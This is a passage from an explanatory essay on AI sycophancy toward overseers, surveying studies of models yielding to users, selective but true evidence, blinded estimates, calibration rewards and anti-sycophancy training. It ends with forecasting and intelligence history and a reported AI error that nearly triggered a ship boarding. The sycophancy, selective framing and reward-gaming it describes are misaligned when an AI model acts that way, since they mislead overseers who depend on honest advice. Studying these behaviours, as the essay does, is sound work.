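A model could also get a good Pander Score by never changing its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested for this by giving four leading models exam questions along with a claim that favored a wrong answer, and varying the claim's source. The models followed the user more often than an unspecified third party, as in BASIL, but they followed experts, reference works and tool results much more often than the user. Sources had more influence when their stated track records were better. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

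The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't giving the user answers they would have changed for a grader. Approval could still have played a part in training, because a habit learned from ratings could persist when no rater is present.

In another comparison, half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus deferred less to users, but an overseer with important new information might have trouble getting Opus to use it. In two smaller models, removing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections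 from credible sources. A developer who reports less sycophancy should therefore also show that the model still responds to good evidence.

### Repeated pushback and stored profiles

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model read the symptoms and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then pressed the model by repeating a belief in a particular illness over three turns, without mentioning any new symptoms. The illness was either a plausible wrong diagnosis, an unrelated disease or a condition the researchers had made up.

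The models ended with the patient's wrong belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of these conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. For the close diagnoses, the rates were lower for Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%). A small shift toward a plausible illness might be justified because patients know their own bodies, but that reason doesn't apply to an invented illness. Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented condition half of the time, while Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Sonnet never did.

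The diagnoses were less stable than the rate of adopting the patient's belief suggests. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model switched to a third diagnosis. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close alternatives, usually to one the patient hadn't suggested. Patients who expressed mild doubt without naming an illness caused more changes than most of those who named one. An overseer who keeps asking "are you sure?" could therefore collect several answers and keep the most convenient one. However, these figures count any change in the top diagnosis, so a switch between two nearly equal candidates counts the same as a complete reversal.

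A model may also learn the overseer's leaning from earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user before a question written to tempt the model into agreeing with that user. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of a different person had little effect, so the extra text wasn't the cause. The rise was smaller when a long conversation separated the description from the question.

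Without any description, the models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of the time) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%). An overseer who has already decided to act may seem closed to disagreement. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

### Selecting true evidence that fits

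An advisor can report an honest probability and still favor the overseer's view through the facts it chooses to mention. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of being real before considering the six independent facts in the file. Three of the facts double the odds and three halve them, so together they leave the probability at 10%. If the advisor lists only the three supporting facts, an overseer who takes them as a fair sample will multiply odds of 1/9 by 8 and arrive at 47%. Each listed fact is true, so checking them one by one won't reveal that the opposing facts were left out.

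Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a similar process. A person sees some initial data d₀ and picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to how probable it seems. An unbiased assistant would supply more examples from the real world, and the person's beliefs would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic assistant supplies examples that would be typical if h* were true. If the person treats these as independent evidence, then on average over the possible choices of h* and examples,

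expected belief in h after the new example = belief in h after d₀

People as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, but each person becomes more certain of their own hypothesis because they keep seeing examples that fit it. The only mistake people make in the model is not realizing how the assistant chose the examples. They don't have to enjoy agreement or ignore unwelcome facts.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, given 2-4-6 as an example. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how confident they were, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another set meant to help. Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule.

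| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no special instructions led to about a fifth as many discoveries as random examples, and it raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot deliberately made sycophantic. In the direct comparison, confirming and contradicting examples differed by 5.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot may also have chosen familiar sequences such as 8-10-12 regardless of what people guessed. Either way, its examples would mislead people who start with a common guess.

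Overseers often ask for selective evidence without meaning to. An overseer might reasonably ask, "What supports the view that this is an attack?", and a list of supporting facts would answer the question. Scoring the advisor's stated probability with a proper scoring rule gives the advisor no reason to add evidence against an attack, and an overseer who fears an inquiry may not ask for it.

### Trust and the final decision

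People seem to notice when an AI agrees with them, but they don't trust it less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisors (by 0.63 standard deviations) and also as more trustworthy (by 0.92). Advisors who seemed more sycophantic, whether AI or human, also seemed less manipulative. In the transcripts, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisors.

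Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance. This is mildly reassuring about an AI's power to change people's behavior. But a sycophantic advisor would also be expected to leave people close to where they started, and participants' first preferences strongly predicted their final donations. An advisor has failed if someone first prefers a needless strike or operation and still prefers it after the advice.

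When the researchers asked the AI directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but its suggestions in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. There is no correct donation, so some of this shift may be politeness. Still, an institution that tests a model with isolated questions could misjudge the answers the model will give an overseer who has already expressed a preference.

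### The overseer's costs as well as the overseer's opinion

These tests vary what the user believes, how firmly the user says it or who else agrees, but not what the user would personally lose from a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest, because they labeled each question by how consequential the user's claim was. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points at both medium and high stakes, though some models were more affected at high stakes and others less. In the human comparisons, raters' preference for agreeable answers roughly doubled from low to high stakes in Chatbot Arena, fell sharply in the Anthropic data and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. But a consequential claim can be equally serious for everyone, so these results don't show how a model treats an overseer who alone would take the blame for a miss.

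The experiments on belief distortion changed the consequences of the two errors, but they didn't include an overseer with an opinion and a private reason for it. A more direct test would keep the evidence and the overseer's stated suspicion the same and change only whether missing a threat would lead to an inquiry that names the overseer. Researchers could then compare the probability the model gives and the facts it mentions in each case. When an inquiry is possible, a good advisor's probability should stay the same or fall slightly, because people who fear an inquiry will voice suspicion on weaker grounds. If the probability rises, or the model leaves out facts that suggest there is no threat, it is treating the overseer's fear of blame as evidence.

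## Trials of procedures and training that keep advice independent

An overseer's leaning can't affect an estimate that the advisor has already recorded. Forensic scientists use a procedure called *sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner records what a fingerprint or DNA sample from the crime scene shows before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can revise that reading later, but the file then shows when it changed and what the examiner had just learned.

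Language models allow a stricter version, because a fresh copy doesn't know what the user told the first copy. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about cleaning. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, and the model had to say in one word whose side it took. The researchers only swapped the labels "my side" and "their side" and changed the order.

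Labeling an account as the user's raised the log-odds that GPT-4.1 would favor it by 9.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For a small Qwen model, the shift was 16.1, and it stayed above 11 under every instruction to disregard the label. Most of these instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but "do not be sycophantic" reversed it, to 5.9 against the user. In a parallel experiment on race and gender, asking GPT-4.1 to imagine not knowing these facts moved its answers further from the ones it gave when that information was left out.

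Showing each model the answer of a blinded copy, which had read about "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "me" and "them", worked better. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer 79% of the time. Some bias remained, since it followed that answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. An institution could avoid this by putting the blinded answer straight into the record, but it would have to run the model twice.

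Someone still has to remove the overseer's leaning from the prompt, and models do this unreliably. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own blinded prompts in the race and gender experiment, 18–33% of them still contained gendered pronouns. A folder name such as "attack evidence" could similarly reveal an overseer's leaning.

### What a blind estimate leaves out

Blind advice can still use what the overseer knows, because the advisor can hear the facts before making a first estimate and the overseer's opinion afterward. For example, "The control room door was open when I arrived" is evidence and belongs in the first estimate, while "I'm sure this is an attack" can come later.

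Once the advisor has recorded 10%, it can make a second estimate that includes the overseer's opinion, weighted by how reliable such opinions have been. In the earlier example, where the overseer's suspicion doubled the odds, the second estimate would be 18%. Recording both figures lets a reviewer see how much the overseer's opinion changed the estimate. Christian and Mazor didn't test this second step, because their users had no private information to contribute. The first estimate can also still be biased, since an overseer who wants to act may pass on mostly the facts that support acting.

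### Recording the overseer's judgment first

The overseer can also write down a probability before seeing the AI's. Over time, these records would show the advisor how accurate the overseer has been, which it needs to know to weigh the overseer's opinion. Overseers may have a selfish reason to agree, since mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

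The drawback of having people answer before they see advice is that they rarely change their minds afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. In the video and rearrest data, people had answered before they saw the AI's prediction, but we can't tell from the pooled figures whether this made them more stubborn.

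### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

Berger and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately, so the AI never advises the overseer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers recombined more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people to calculate how this would have worked. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. It also beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses were on a task where people working alone did little better than chance.

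A short model explains the difference. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. When the person and the AI disagree, let r be how often the person follows correct advice and w how often the person follows wrong advice. Then

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ar

accuracy of the tree = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term in each line covers cases where both the person and the AI are right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With r at 34% and w at 20%, as in the pooled data, accuracy is 75.4% with advice and 82.6% with the tree.

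The second formula overestimates accuracy because it treats human and AI mistakes as unrelated. In the data, the tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but overruled a wrong one only 47% of the time. At those rates, the tree's accuracy in the example is 79.6%. That is still better than advice but no better than the AI alone, so the reason to prefer the tree would be that a person approves every decision.

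Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why advice does worse. People may be poor at telling good advice from bad, measured as d′ = z(r) − z(w), where r and w are the rates of following right and wrong advice and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. They may also be generally reluctant to take advice, measured as c = −[z(r) + z(w)]/2. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43, where zero means following good and bad advice equally often, and a c of about 0.63, which indicates reluctance. Removing only the reluctance in the example would raise accuracy from 75.4% to 78.2%, but people would follow wrong advice about twice as often. The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

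Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it is a poor measure for an overseer under pressure to act. The tree identified more of the true cases than advice did in every dataset, but it cleared more of the false ones in only half of them. The choice of tiebreaker also matters. In an invented example where the three judgments are independent, frightened overseers act on 60% of harmless cases and the AI flags 10% of them. If the tiebreaker is equally frightened, the tree still leads to action on 41% of harmless cases. If the tiebreaker would act on only 20%, that falls to 18%. The tiebreaker should therefore be someone an inquiry wouldn't name.

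### Withholding advice that is unlikely to help

Advice that contradicts an expert takes time to consider, and the expert may reject it anyway. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes a system that gives advice only when the expected benefit outweighs the time spent considering it. The expert judges first, and the system then estimates how likely the expert is to be wrong and to accept a correction. In tests that combined real data with simulated responses to advice, the system added more value than the alternatives and mostly avoided making experts' decisions worse. Before using it, an institution has to collect data on each expert's accuracy, confidence and habits.

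This method could fail badly with an overseer who wants to act, because the system would be least likely to give a low estimate to the people who most need to hear it. At a probability of 10%, holding back is better for the institution than acting by an expected 0.6. Advice to hold back is therefore worth 0.3 if the overseer accepts it half the time, but only 0.12 if the overseer accepts it a fifth of the time. If the burden of discussing the disagreement were 0.15, the system would stay silent in the second case. A better compromise is to record the probability every time, even when the system doesn't interrupt the overseer, so that silence can't hide an unwelcome estimate.

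### Asking for the other side

Bhalla and Gligorić, whose SWAY score compares a model's answers when the user nudges it in opposite directions, also tested a prompt meant to reduce the difference. It contains 10 worked examples in which the model notes what the user seems to believe, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, consults its general knowledge and then answers.

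On contested debate questions from users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model sided with a position about 25 times as often when nudged toward it as when nudged away. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but Gemma 3 4B's was still 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37, so it tended to contradict the user. Simply telling the models not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made Llama more sycophantic.

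Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignore its users altogether. Its answers still changed when the researchers added explicit evidence for or against a claim. This is encouraging, but the other models might not behave the same way.

An overseer could similarly ask for the strongest evidence against the favored action. These tests involved no overseers, so they don't show whether such evidence would change an overseer's decision. Giving only that evidence can also mislead. In the earlier example with three facts on each side, an overseer who saw only the three opposing facts would estimate 1.4% instead of 10%. The advisor should give the strongest facts on both sides, even if the overseer asks for only one side.

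### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers and nothing else, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and added a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting q = p.

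The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, a model could still gain by doing this, even if correct answers were rewarded. If it had a 50% chance of being right and reported that honestly, it would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

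Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, fixed the answer first and trained only the confidence, which let them use a logarithmic score safely. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, gave the answer and the confidence separate rewards. They found that a combined reward like Damani and colleagues' lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Damani and colleagues had seen little loss on general questions (62.1% correct, compared with 63.0% without the penalty).

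| Study | Main test | Calibration error before and after training | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Questions requiring several facts | 0.53 to 0.03 | 0.40 to 0.21 on average |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trivia | 0.35 to 0.02 | 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exams, 0.28 to 0.29 on common sense |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.44 to 0.13 | – |

(Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.21 means a gap of 21 percentage points. All three rows are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.)

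The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. In the longest attempt, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy was between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this shows only that the method can fail when it is barely tuned.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a target t set by the user, such as 90%, and to decline otherwise. The scoring is the same as in Wang and colleagues' exam test, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An earlier attempt failed because a common training method rescales the rewards within each batch of answers. If a batch contains only wrong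 answers and refusals, for example, the rescaling makes a penalty of 9 equivalent to a penalty of 1. The newer method removes that step and reduces the largest rewards and penalties as training goes on.

When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. Another drawback for an overseer is that this design shows whether the model answered or declined, but not the probability behind that decision.

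None of these studies put an overseer's opinion in the prompt, so they don't show that calibrated models resist pressure. In principle, training with a proper scoring rule could teach a model how much weight to give a user's opinion, if the prompts included opinions and the model was scored against actual outcomes. That requires known outcomes, so quizzes are easier to use than decisions with selective labels, where outcomes are observed only for some cases.

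### Training against agreement

Changing how raters reward a model may not be enough to stop it from agreeing too much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Sycophancy arose mainly in the first two stages, when the models learned from general text and from example answers, before any training on people's preferences.

Developers can instead directly train a model not to agree with a user just because the user prefers an answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes pairing a plain question with a version that adds a user's preference for a wrong answer, then training the model to respond to both with its own answer to the plain question. This suits cases where the user adds only a preference, but it would be harmful if the user added useful evidence, because the target answer was produced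 without that evidence.

Training a model only on users who are right can teach it to agree with wrong answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, then confirmed wrong answers too. A good training set therefore needs users who are right, users who are wrong and users who supply real evidence.

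In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that earlier remedies often made models reject users' correct statements and defend their own mistakes. Their method doesn't reward disagreement itself, but each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. They report that it made three small models 32–46% more truthful under pressure from users. Like the calibration rewards, the method needs questions with known answers.

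The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from Shapira and colleagues. When they prompted leading models to be less sycophantic, the models also adopted fewer suggestions from textbooks, experts and tools, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The declines in sycophancy and in adopted suggestions had a correlation of 0.87.

More precise changes inside the model might avoid the trade-off. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a few components carry a user's stated opinion to the answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But a model can answer ordinary questions well and still refuse a valid correction, so its response to valid corrections needs a separate test. A different set of components responded to "are you sure?", so a single repair wouldn't cover both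 kinds of pressure.

### A sample report

The table shows how an advisor could report the 10% case from the worked example. In this invented version, the duty manager of a water utility wants to shut down a pumping station because of a possible cyberattack.

| Part of the report | Sample wording | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | There is a 10% chance that someone is tampering with the pump controls. The advisor recorded this before seeing the duty manager's opinion. | Good for showing a number: it improved decisions in the road and protection games. Early for recording it blind: Christian and Mazor tested two models. |
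| Main evidence each way | For: a login from an unknown address, followed by two changed settings. Against: a contractor had booked maintenance for that hour, and both settings are within safe limits. | Indirect: considering the opposite view made most models less sycophantic in Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, which had no human overseers. |
| What would change the estimate | If the contractor denies making the changes, 40%. If the contractor confirms making them, 2.5%. | None from these studies. |
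| Threshold | Shut down above 25%, because the utility treats a missed attack as three times as bad as a needless shutdown. | Mixed: adding a recommendation to a probability helped in the protection game but showed little clear benefit in the road game. |
| Whose costs | These are costs to the utility and its customers. They leave out any consequences for the duty manager. | None from these studies. |

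The reader can use the third row to check the first. If there is a 20% chance that the contractor will deny making the changes, the weighted average of the two possible estimates is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 10%. The third row also shows a nervous manager that calling the contractor would be useful and much cheaper than a shutdown.

A manager who fears an inquiry may still shut the station down at 10%, even after reading that the threshold is 25%. Kentucky's bail law is the best hint that an official standard can help, because it seems to have protected judges from blame for lenient decisions. The utility could offer managers similar protection by promising to judge them by the 25% rule, even after a miss. About one in ten of the cases rated 10% will be real, so the utility will eventually have to keep that promise.

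The records would also help the utility tell whether the manager shuts the station down out of knowledge or fear. Suppose the advisor reports a 10% chance of an attack in 100 cases, the manager shuts the station down in 20 of them, and investigators later establish what happened in each. If 8 of the 20 were real attacks, the manager knew something the advisor didn't and was right to act. If only 2 were real, the manager chose no better than chance, and the utility paid for 18 needless shutdowns.

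## The record of forecasters, intelligence analysts and military AI

Weather forecasters are the easiest advisors to check, because what people do about a forecast doesn't change whether it rains. A leading American forecaster still overstated small chances of rain, even though any viewer could have compared the forecasts with the weather.

### Rain forecasts and the fear of blame

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 US locations. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% were not. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time.

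Silver attributes the forecasts' bias toward rain to blame. People curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic, but they treat an unexpectedly dry day as a bonus. Bruce Rose, then the channel's principal scientist, told Silver that if the forecasts were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

The pattern of errors fits this explanation fairly well. Only the forecasts that sounded like "it will stay dry" were too high, and those are the ones that leave a forecaster exposed if it rains. A forecaster who says 40% has already given a warning. Raising 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75. If forecasters had done that to every forecast, a belief of 30% would have become a report of 67%, and forecasts in the middle of the range would have been badly off too.

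Bickel and Kim say the channel's forecasting procedure can explain the poor calibration at both ends of the scale, so individual forecasters' fear of complaints may not be the cause, though someone may have designed the procedure to avoid angering viewers. Fear of unexpected rain also doesn't explain why forecasts more than six days ahead avoided 50%. A wish to appear decisive seems a better explanation.

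A comparison with the government's forecasters also supports Silver. He reports that when the National Weather Service forecasts a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. The service doesn't depend on viewers for its income, although it also differs from the channel in other ways.

The bias hurts people who take the forecast at face value. Suppose a farmer loses 1 by covering hay on a dry day and 9 by leaving it out in the rain, so covering it makes sense when the chance of rain is above 10%. Over 100 days with a forecast of 20% and a true chance of 5%, the farmer covers the hay every time and loses 95, compared with 45 if the hay had been left uncovered. A farmer who kept records could learn to read 20% as 5%, but few viewers keep records.

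In the economic models, honest reporting returned when the overseer learned the truth often enough. The channel's viewers learned the truth every day, yet the bias survived, probably because they remembered one kind of error and forgot the other. A proper scoring rule would have penalized the bias, but nobody was grading the channel with one.

### Words for probability in intelligence

Intelligence analysts rarely learn by the next day whether they were right, and for a long time they avoided numbers. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, describes the confusion this caused in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 the office had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility". When a senior State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who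 had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for expressions of probability. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable", 75%, give or take about 12; and "probably not", 30%, give or take about 10. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, disliked putting numbers on judgments at all.

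The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), follows the same idea. The table shows the directive's ranges next to the two thresholds from the worked example, 25% for the institution and 5% for the overseer.

| ICD 203 term | Range | Institution's better choice | Overseer's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | hold | hold |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | hold | act |
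| Unlikely | 20–45% | depends on the number | act |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | act | act |
| Likely | 55–80% | act | act |
| Very likely | 80–95% | act | act |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | act | act |

"Very unlikely" covers most of the range of probabilities in which the overseer and the institution disagree. "Unlikely" is worse for the institution, because an analyst can use it for both 22% and 40%, and the institution wants different decisions in those two cases. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into categories like these and found that the forecasts became less accurate. When analysts write only the word, readers can also interpret it as a higher probability if the outcome is severe, as the laboratory work on verbal probabilities found.

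Two other rules in ICD 203 matter when an overseer leans toward acting. Analysts must not shape an assessment to suit a particular audience or policy. They must also distinguish likelihood from *confidence*, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and must not put the two in the same sentence. An analyst can have low confidence in a 10% estimate because the sources are thin. An overseer who wants to act might take "low confidence" to mean that the true likelihood is probably higher than 10%, when it could as easily be lower.

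### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that, if left unchecked, it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They expressed high confidence that the weapons programs were continuing. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

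The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their prewar judgments on Iraq, although several Democratic members thought the report gave an incomplete picture of the pressure. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) reported that analysts denied altering any judgment for political reasons, but that they had worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom. In Britain, the Butler review (2004) found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that ministers and officials had relied on the intelligence more than it justified.

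The inquiries did find poor analysis. The Senate committee concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. It also described *layering*, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three steps, each 80% likely if the previous one holds, it is about 51% likely, but an analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will report 80%.

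The agencies also removed caveats when they prepared a public version of the estimate, so readers who couldn't see the original didn't learn of some of the uncertainty the analysts had stated.

I don't think the findings on pressure settle the question of incentives, because investigators look for someone who gave an order or made a threat.

Prendergast's yes-men need only a boss whose view they can guess. The analysts also had reason to fear missing a threat. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and Congress and the press were criticizing the agencies for failing to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. If those experiences raised the analysts' estimates as well as their caution, that was belief distortion, but no inquiry could measure it.

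In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) gives the best argument that political pressure was not the main cause of the intelligence failure on Iraq. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the American agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. On that view, the analysts should have reported something like "likely, on thin evidence", and an administration determined to act might well have invaded anyway.

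### How accurate intelligence forecasts usually are

The Iraq estimate is famous because it was wrong, so it is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The forecasts had very good discrimination and calibration. Senior analysts' forecasts had better discrimination than those of junior analysts.

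The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They gave probabilities closer to 50% than their skill justified, especially when the forecast was hard or important for policy. Unlike The Weather Channel's bias toward rain, this pulled high probabilities down as well as low ones up. But for an overseer who acts on any probability above 5%, only the errors at the low end matter. That overseer will act if an analyst has good grounds for 2% but reports 8%.

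Analysts may hedge on important questions because a confident mistake would embarrass them, though the study wasn't designed to test that. Mandel and Barnes did remove much of the underconfidence by recalibrating the numbers afterward, which they could do because the forecasts had numbers attached and the outcomes were available. The results come from one country's analysts and may not carry over to secret weapons programs, where the answer can stay hidden for years.

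### Whether numbers make officials bolder

One old objection to numerical probabilities is that they look scientific and so encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this objection in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving national security professionals descriptions of proposed actions that stated the key uncertainties either in words or in numbers.

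Professionals who saw the numbers were instead less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. This is the closest experimental evidence for giving a number to an overseer who is prone to act, because the participants make such decisions for a living. The result is consistent with the protection game, in which probabilities helped players abandon a costly habit.

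However, a format that reduces support for action will cause misses when the action is worthwhile. The professionals also didn't have to fear an inquiry, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a number makes people who fear one more hesitant to act.

A second finding is that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly the least accurate among them. Asking overseers to write down their own probability first could have the same effect. An advisor that knew the overseers' past accuracy could still use their figures, but a reader who took the figures at face value could be misled. The researchers think training might correct the problem.

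### Automation bias in defense

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how people use an AI's advice in a military setting. Their 9,000 adult participants from nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and leveled off among those who knew the most.

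So a short introduction to an AI system could make officers rely on it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their choices. As with the clinicians, both reluctance and over-reliance occur, and the balance depends on the person and the task.

Reports from Gaza describe heavier reliance on AI. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the Israeli magazine *+972*, which reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify members of Hamas, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

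Most of these cases don't provide an error rate, and having one doesn't settle the decision. If 90% of the people on a list are correctly identified, and nothing distinguishes one name from another, attacking them passes the threshold only if killing a wrongly identified person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a correctly identified one. (Counting bystanders would make the requirement stricter.) The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 91%, so a court applying it would not convict on Lavender's identification alone. A commander might use a different ratio in war, but someone has to choose it, and people wrongly on the list may be killed as a result.

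### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode that September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

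*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes what four people told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Officials stopped the operation after looking more closely at the intelligence. By then, military aircraft were in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board.

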